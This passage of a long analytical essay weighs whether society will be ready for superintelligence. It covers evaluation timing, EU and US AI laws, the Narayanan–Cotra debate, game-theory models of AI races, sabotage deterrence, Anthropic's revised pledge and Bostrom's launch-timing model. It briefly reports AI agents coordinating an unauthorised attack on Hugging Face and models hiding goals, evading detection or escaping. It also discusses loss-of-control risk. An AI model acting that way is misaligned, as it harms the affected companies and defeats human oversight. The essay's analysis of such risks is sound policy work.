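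Suppose k is 0.1 per point. When a model is 10 points past the threshold, there is a 63% chance that the tests have shown it. If there are too few tests for the more severe dangers and k is only 0.05, the chance is 39%. The chance depends on the distance past the threshold rather than the time since the model crossed it. So if AI progress doubles in speed, evaluators have to build new tests twice as fast to keep the same k at the frontier. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for severe dangers well beyond it. It is hard to persuade people to invest in the second kind, because today's models fail such tests and the results look reassuring.

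### What the law requires, and from when

The European Union has the strongest law in force. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, and it can fine providers and restrict or recall a model on the European market. It is much less clear whether the Commission could stop a training run in California, or a model a company uses only for its own research.

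Other parts of the Act have been delayed. The duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The dates were moved partly because the technical standards that companies would have to follow were not ready.

In the United States, most of the binding rules come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. At the federal level, President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls,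 an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, but no court can enforce the accord.

A delay of this kind matters more when AI is improving quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If that trend held, task length would double four times during the 16-month European postponement, for example from two hours to 32. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would grow from two hours to about ten.

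The comparison has limits. Rules about job applications would do little to make a superintelligence safe, so the postponement is better evidence of how slowly institutions prepare than of a missing safeguard for the most advanced models. Task length is also only one measure of capability. Still, a postponement that seems modest to officials in Brussels is long enough for developers to release several generations of models, so officials will be applying rules written for one generation to another.

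The laws meet some parts of the requirement that overseers be able to understand, prohibit and override better than others. Reporting duties help officials understand, and European law gives them some power to prohibit, at least over sales. None of these measures clearly lets an official halt a dangerous training run within hours, wherever it takes place.

### Does capability bring readiness with it?

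Optimists reply that readiness should not be measured separately from capability, because capability produces much of that readiness. Their case is good, and events in 2026 support parts of it.

Safety researchers can learn some things only by studying advanced systems. They could not have learned to monitor written reasoning before models reasoned in writing, or studied how hundreds of competent agents coordinate before developers could run that many. Theorists such as Bostrom had warned for years that AI systems might pursue their goals in unwanted ways, but researchers now have detailed records of it happening.

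Lessons can come too late to prevent harm. The lesson about coordinated agents came after they had attacked a real company, and an attack by a more dangerous system might have left nobody able to learn from it. Advances can also make lessons from earlier systems obsolete, as Astra's less readable reasoning did. And people need time to turn lessons into safeguards before the next model arrives. A contest to reach AGI first would shorten that time if it became a race to the bottom on safety practices, as Rendall and colleagues warn it could.

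The second part of the optimists' case is that AI can do safety research itself. Anthropic's August study supports this, which means a funder that can't hire a hundred more alignment researchers can still expand safety research by paying for more computing time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while moving it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

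In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research and using more of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance starts lower. Both changes cut the hazard, the total of the yearly or monthly risks, by nearly half. The result is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. If the model is right, more compute for safety can greatly reduce the risk even without much delay. But 51% is still about even odds of catastrophe, and the size of the benefit depends on the same unmeasured effect of safety research as in Gan's earlier model.

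AI systems that do research can work on capability as well as safety. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the same July week, twice the share that went to safety. The two categories may overlap, since AI systems also do safety research. Still, if companies divide AI labour the way they divide their other resources, most of it will go to capability. Capability work is also easier to automate, because a benchmark can show immediately whether an algorithm is faster, while a method for detecting hidden goals may seem to work until it is used on a model that can evade it.

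Visible danger attracts attention and money, and the optimists' case is stronger here. Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency to rapid progress in AI, coding agents, the revenue growth of AI companies and its leaders' own use of the technology. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Redwood Research is receiving its large new grant after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Growing AI capability has therefore directly increased one kind of readiness effort.

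Visible danger has done much less to strengthen the law so far. The European, Californian and New York laws had all been passed before the summer's incidents. Europe's postponement took effect eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, although lawmakers had negotiated it earlier. The White House accord did follow the incidents, and governments rarely act within about ten weeks, but it came that quickly partly because it wasn't binding. If visible danger mainly produces grants and voluntary promises, then rising AI capability does much more to advance research than to prepare institutions.

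### Slow adoption as a source of time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a different reason to expect enough time. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products across society happen at different speeds, and that the later stages are slow. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners gained little from electric motors until they reorganized the buildings and the work around them.

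Narayanan defended the argument against Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, in their written conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He argued that the outside world limits the speed of AI. An agent that books travel or drives a car will make mistakes in unusual situations, and it can learn to handle them only by encountering them while doing real work in organizations. That takes time, and where mistakes are serious, people don't want an agent to practise on them. He pointed out that AI research assistants, whose mistakes a reader can ignore, have worked better than agents that spend money. He therefore expected the effects of AI to spread gradually over decades, whatever happens inside the companies.

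If that is right, safeguards can develop alongside the harms. Narayanan thinks society should assume that every model can escape, and should not rely on preventing it. When weak models spread, people build defences against them and strengthen those defences as the models improve. Strict controls can make society more fragile, because if they fail, the first escaped model people face will be a very strong one. He would also rather protect the points where attackers can be stopped, for example by screening orders for biological materials, than pause AI development.

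Cotra accepts that AI may take a long time to replace the last doctor or lawyer, but she is asking where the first explosive consequence will occur, and it only has to occur in one place. Her main worry is that companies will apply AI almost entirely to AI research, spending just enough on products to keep investors interested. A system could then learn from code, games, simulations and work inside the company, and use those skills in the outside world with little further practice. She adds that criminals won't wait for regulators' approval. The plan to use some AI systems to defend against others could also fail if misaligned systems cooperated.

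Cotra and Narayanan agree on some evidence that would help decide between their views. Both think it matters how well skills learned in simulations transfer to messy tasks. Cotra asked how Narayanan would react if records from inside AI companies showed systems getting broad authority, leading teams and moving large sums of money. He replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He supported transparency rules that would reveal such evidence, and pointed out that they restrict companies much less than a ban on releasing powerful models would.

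Some of those records now exist in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs outside checking, but the increase is the kind of change Cotra predicted, and it happened where she expected it.

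The Hugging Face attack is also relevant to her last point, since hundreds of agents cooperated on something their developer had not authorized. Narayanan can fairly answer that it was the kind of small, early harm he expects society to learn from. In April 2025 he thought cybersecurity was in fairly good shape, and said he would reconsider if the balance shifted toward attackers. One attack is too little evidence to tell how that balance is changing.

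They disagree partly because they have different kinds of readiness in mind. Slow adoption gives hospitals, courts and schools time to adapt, and it can delay mass unemployment. It protects much less against a dangerous system inside an AI company, where adoption is fastest and needs no outside approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect more time to absorb ordinary AI, but a weaker reason to expect more time for alignment or security.

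### What money can speed up

Security is the part of readiness that money can most readily improve. A company can buy better locks, hire experts to try to break in, and isolate its tests more carefully. Outside funders can help too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies, aimed at leaks and escapes before a model is released. The work still takes months, but it can start without the discovery of a new principle.

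Funding can also speed up alignment research, within limits. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, and took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into the field. But Coefficient Giving notes that organizations need time to hire, expand and make plans, so it values money given now above money given in two years. AI systems that do research may loosen this limit for problems whose solutions people can check. Progress on other problems may still depend on insights that can't be scheduled.

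Institutions need both money and time. Money can pay for inspectors, computers and salaries high enough to attract experts from the companies, and a government that spent it now could have a competent agency ready when its legal powers began. But money does little to shorten a legislative session, a court case or the period companies get to comply, so doubling safety grants again would not change the legal timetables in New York, Illinois and Brussels.

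Agreements between states depend on time even more. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers took decades to develop strategies and procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and have no equivalent for AI more advanced than people. AI is also harder to count than missiles. Grants can pay for research on verification and for meetings between experts, but governments build trust by making small promises and seeing each other keep them, which takes years.

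Society's ability to absorb the change is probably the part of readiness that takes longest to build. A rich government can fund training programmes and unemployment insurance fairly quickly, but people also have to learn which systems deserve trust, organizations have to redesign their work, and voters have to accept the new rules. Narayanan warns that governments lose legitimacy when they impose heavy restrictions to prevent risks that many citizens consider speculative. Public consent therefore takes persuasion as well as funding, and people may not give it until they have seen some of the harm themselves.

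## How rivalry affects haste and safety

Most of the work of getting ready for superintelligence takes time, and rivalry can reduce the time available. In a race, each developer or state speeds up because it fears that a rival will build superintelligence first. This makes superintelligence arrive sooner and may also make its builder less careful. Researchers have studied this possible loss of care with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They disagree about whether rivals are bound to race, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

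### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The contest works as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c, anywhere between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
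4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, a team that lowers its own by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. Its AI also becomes ε more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only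 if the team wins, which has a chance of 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

More teams make disaster more likely because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while it gains as much as before from a small cut in safety. With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Additional projects therefore make the winner less careful, as well as making it more likely that somebody succeeds, as in the many-projects calculation. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

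Teams that know about each other's progress are usually less careful. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with μ = 2 and e = 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The stronger team then wins with a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

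If both sides know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its rival's enmity. Here that level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. The leader might prefer a level of 0.5, but then the rival could win by choosing anything below 0.2. With enmity at 1, the rival would prefer even a small chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. A level of 0.3 is the highest at which the rival can't overtake the leader even by taking no precautions.

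These are the chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As an exception, more teams can lower the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

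The result about information complicates the case for AI companies being more open about their progress. Companies publish test scores with each new AI model, so they already know a good deal about how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out the effect of secrecy on trust. They acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and teams that don't trust each other will find it hard to agree to be careful.

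This model doesn't include time, so it measures how much safety rivals give up but not how much sooner they finish. It also assumes that any team willing to go more slowly can be completely safe (s = 1). If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even a patient team can't choose that level of safety. The model also doesn't give teams the option to stop.

### When states can choose to pause

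Many critics of a moratorium on superintelligence think it would fail because each state would do better by breaking it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this claim with two states that can each race or pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely costs a state nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
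- The cost of lost control, C, uses a scale on which winning safely is worth 1. It can be much larger than 1, so lost control can be far worse than defeat.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how loosely capability determines who wins.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while one that races has a level of 0.85, so if the racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. But racing makes a state more likely to win against one that pauses.

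Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it will pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. This produces four situations:

- In preemption, C is too low to restrain either state, and both race.
- In trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- In safe harmony, C is so high that both pause.
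- In subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because cutting corners gives it a chance to catch up.

The formulas are in the paper's appendix. Suppose the two states are level and the winner takes everything, so Δ = 0 and W = 1. Let B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is the safety level of a racing state. In the formulas below, e is the constant 2.718..., not enmity.

Threshold for pausing if the rival pauses: C = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

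Threshold for pausing even if the rival races: C = 0.5 × s(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Suppose C = 2, so that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that raced alone would have an 82% chance of winning, but each win would be worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average, so racing would be worth 0.45, less than pausing. But if the rival is racing, racing is worth 0.125 and pausing is worth −0.06. Each state therefore does what it expects the other to do.

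If uncertainty doubles to σ = 0.2, racing alone raises the chance of winning to only 68%. The thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16, and the result changes for some values of C:

| Cost of lost control (C) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both race | Depends on trust |
| 2 | Depends on trust | Depends on trust |
| 3 | Depends on trust | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. The model leaves out a further reason not to hurry, which a state would have if it shared LeCun's doubts about current methods.

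The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. In the model, this number determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state gains by it. If the risk were 5%, the thresholds at σ = 0.1 would be 2.93 and 5.16. A mutual pause would then become possible only at a higher C than at 15%, but both states would pause regardless at a lower one. The model also assumes that pausing removes all the danger, which is far from certain.

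Whether real governments are above the lower threshold depends on how bad they believe losing control of AI would be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so concern can fall as well as rise. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the group's summary of the paper for general readers, treats whether the conditions for a pause currently hold as a separate question.

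### Does shared ruin deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that states may race no matter how severe the danger is. Suppose the winner takes everything, a safe AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and the chance that it is safe is π. If it isn't safe, both states are ruined and each loses D. The state that deploys first expects a payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the other expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it doesn't affect whether a state would rather be first.

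Being first is better than being second whenever V is above I/π, but deploying is worth more than nothing only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The paper calls the range between these values the suicide region, where a state hurries to deploy something it expects to leave it worse off. If π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If D doubles to 200, the lower end stays at 12.5 and the upper end rises to 62.5. A worse catastrophe therefore gives the states no reason to wait, but makes it more likely that deploying will harm them both.

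Nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a state that does not attack usually survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a competitor from a rival's mistake.

The result is even worse if each side believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D at 100, getting there first is worth an extra 10 to the developer because it prevents the rival's more dangerous deployment. That covers the whole investment cost, so the developer would rather be first even if safe AGI were worth almost nothing. Its incentive to hurry grows with its fear of catastrophe. Coxon described Anthropic's staff in a similar way, saying they raced because they trusted nobody else.

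*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous if its supporters are right in their main assumption, that the first state to have it gains a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival that expected its weapons to become useless might attack before the project was finished. Only a very sudden jump in capability would give such an advantage, and it would leave little time to adapt methods for controlling the system. Whoever controlled the system would also have the same advantage over their own country, which could end democracy there.

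Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, the chance would have to be above 50%. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that inspections needn't be perfect, provided that mutual restraint is far better than racing. They chose the 10 only as an illustration, and a leader who thought losing control of the AI was unlikely might put it much lower.

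The models differ mainly in whether rivals can hold back together and in what lost control would cost compared with defeat:

| Model | Can rivals hold back together? | Cost of lost control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, they choose only how careful to be | At least as bad as a rival's success | Close rivals take fewer precautions |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Can be far worse than defeat | Racing, trust or a pause, depending on the numbers |
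| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No, the rival will deploy if a state waits | Any size, but the same for both | Both race |
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes, if each can check on the other | A threat to the state's survival, as are war and defeat | They hold back if they trust each other |

The suicide region exists because the rival's decision is already fixed. If one state's waiting only lets the other deploy at once, with the same chance of ruin, waiting achieves nothing. But if both would wait, they would have more time for safety research and ruin would be less likely, so D would matter again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly contrasts its model with a RAND Corporation model in which the players choose before the race begins. The paper argues that inspections could make states willing to wait again while they show that a rival is far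 from success. But inspections might set off a final sprint once they show that the rival is close.

Timing matters because states that are only beginning to compete can still choose between the two outcomes of the trust dilemma. Once each is sure that the other will deploy as soon as it can, they may be in the suicide region even if both would have preferred a pause.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). He argues that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could dominate every other country and make its own rule permanent. Since China might build it even if the United States did not, he thinks democracies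 have to build it first.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes AI development safer. A country well ahead of its rival can slow down at the most dangerous stage and spend the time on alignment, whereas a country level with its rival would risk falling behind if it did. He adds that the United States could then use its lead to oversee international safety rules.

American officials have made parts of this case. A congressional commission's top recommendation in 2024 was a Manhattan Project for AGI, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. In *Please don't win the AI race*, a critic quotes Trump as saying that America started the AI race and is going to win it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that the head of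 the Chinese company Alibaba had announced plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are known, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. In practice, a lead helps safety only if it is long enough, the leader keeps it, and the leader spends the time on safety.

A lead of a few months would not cover the 17 months of safety work in Gan's scenario, though nobody knows how long a lead would be enough.

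Keeping the lead may be harder still. Spies from another state might steal the weights or the research, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman argue that strict security might drive away talented researchers and would probably concentrate the project in a few places, where one attack could destroy it. They see a dilemma for the leader, whose rivals can keep up if spying works and may think that an attack is the only way to stop the project if it doesn't.

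The leader also has to want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator inside the United States. Aschenbrenner's plan would also require China either to accept an American safety regime or to be disarmed without unacceptable losses, and it assumes that China would not go to war first.

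Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers and overestimate the prize. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, W would be well below 1, and states would have less reason to race. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, likewise thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. These criticisms aren't fully independent, since Dung also co-wrote Roussel's paper.

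Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't publicly talk or act as if it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from it. The United States has not behaved consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

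That is reasonable evidence about China's public behaviour, but weaker evidence about what its leaders want. Alibaba's plans show that at least one large Chinese company is aiming for superintelligence, but not that China has a national programme to build it. The uncertainty matters because misjudging China's intentions has different consequences in each direction. The United States may lose its lead if it slows down alone while China is racing. If it hurries when China isn't racing, it gives up time for safety and may also persuade China to start.

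### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence as an alternative to an open race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, a state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, so it would not try. Rivals could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

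They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that without such restraint, fear of a rival could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". If deterrence worked, it would lower the arrival rate of superintelligence without requiring much trust, because each state would rely on its own ability to interfere.

Deterrence requires a state to notice a dangerous project in time, which may be difficult. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but not a better training method used inside it. Rendall and colleagues add that assessments of AI's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Researchers disagree about whether cyberattacks would stop a project. Even a successful attack might only delay the project if the developer had copies of the model's weights elsewhere.

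The threat also has to be believable. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless. They also expect leaders who have never seen a superintelligence to dismiss the danger as science fiction. On the other hand, states have taken enormous risks to keep a rival from gaining an advantage. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

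A threat of sabotage that rivals only partly believe could be worse than no threat. A state that feared sabotage might hide its project, spread it across many sites, and hurry through the stage at which an attack could still stop it. Both responses would leave less time for outside checks. The threat is most likely to prevent a race if both sides can see what the other is building and have agreed what would provoke an attack. But states that can manage this may be able to agree on limits without the threat.

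### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

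This roughly matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which caution depends on the size of the lead. Roussel and colleagues' model also fits. At C = 2 and σ = 0.1, a state that is well ahead pauses whatever its rival does, while one that is level pauses only if it expects its rival to pause too. The suicide-region model fits less well. It explains why a company would drop the pledge, but not why a large lead would make it willing to pause if it still expected its rivals to deploy as soon as they could.

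One company's policy can't show which model is right, and competition may not be the only reason Anthropic changed its pledge, since Amodei has complained that rigid safety requirements can waste effort. Changing a pledge is also different from taking fewer precautions, and even Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. But the change removed a promise that rivals could have relied on, so after February 2026 a company considering a pause had less reason than in 2025 to hope that Anthropic would stop under similar conditions.

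Companies may find it easier than states to slow down together. In September 2026, Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, as one would expect if each wanted to slow down but not alone. The US government could require all American companies to slow down, so they wouldn't have to trust each other. The United States and China have no such authority above them, which Rendall and colleagues say is why a race to the bottom is harder to control between states.

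### Who gets the money

Extra funding can intensify a race or only lengthen the leader's lead, depending on who receives it. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and each knows the other's. Suppose that funding raises the recipient's capability directly:

| Who gets the funding | Capabilities afterwards | Lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 and 1.2 | 0.3 | 70% |
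| The leader | 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The rival | 1.5 and 1.4 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Both equally | 1.7 and 1.4 | 0.3 | 70% |
| A new team | 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2 | 0.1 | 90% |

Equal funding for both teams seems harmless in the model only because it leaves out how long development takes. In reality, both teams would probably finish sooner, and society would have less time to prepare.

A longer lead can make catastrophe more likely if the rivals would otherwise have paused together. In Roussel and colleagues' model, again with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, two level states face no chance of catastrophe if they trust each other and pause, and a 15% chance if they race. If funding gives one of them a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever happens, but the laggard races and has a 38% chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, which is lower than if both states had raced but higher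 than if both had paused.

Funding lengthens a lead only if rivals can't match it. If a surge of spending in one country frightens its rival into spending more, the gap may close again while both move faster. A leader that spends all the extra money on capability doesn't become safer, and a leader whose model weights are easy to steal may also be funding its rival's progress.

The money invested in AI in 2026 probably had both effects. Most of the spending described earlier came from American companies, so it may have extended the US lead over China. But it was spread across close competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and gave each of them the means to keep up with the others. Anthropic's $81 billion share sale could make a pause more likely under its new policy if the money gave it a significant lead. But Anthropic would have to pull ahead of competitors that include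 Google, whose parent company can spend more than $81 billion in a year.

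## Whether being unready is a reason to wait

Even if investment does make it more likely that superintelligence arrives before society is ready, slowing down could be a mistake, because people die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, and thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and restore the old to youthful health. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for severe heart disease. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, a patient who refuses the operation is still in danger from the disease.

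### The simplest case for launching

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that without superintelligence the average person has 40 more years to live, because life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

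Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Average remaining life is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

At that limit, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth the same, on average, as a certain 40.

The result depends on superintelligence stopping ageing. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be about 67%.

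When a commenter objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that taking a risk up to that level raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. His paper also gives a reason not to rely on averages: few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even if heads also paid $10,000.

### How long to wait

In practice, launching superintelligence later is also an option. Each year in Bostrom's second model, safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction, while about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit.

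Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, but only 97.5% of people survive that year. A person's chance of living to enjoy the benefits is then 0.55 × 0.975, or about 54%, so waiting is worthwhile. If safety work cut the risk by only a hundredth each year, that chance would be 0.505 × 0.975, or about 49%, and waiting would make things worse.

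The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a success (1/1,400), and r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the fraction by which the risk falls each year. These are some of the resulting delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the launch risk worked out from the formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
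|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting leads to more deaths and adds little safety, and when it is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. The longest delays are justified at intermediate rates, when safety improves quickly enough to be worth waiting for but slowly enough to take years.

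In this model, therefore, being unready justifies waiting only if society is also getting ready at a reasonable speed. If safety work achieved nothing, launching at once would be the model's best option at any risk up to 97%.

Bostrom also tests other assumptions. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay drops to 6.7 years, and if people also dislike gambling with their lives, it is 8.4. These delays are fairly similar, but if the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same changes move the best delay from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years. The model is therefore least reliable when safety progress is slow, and nobody has measured how fast safety is progressing.

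### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Safety progress may also speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the finished system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects such a "safety windfall", which would fade as researchers solved the easier problems.

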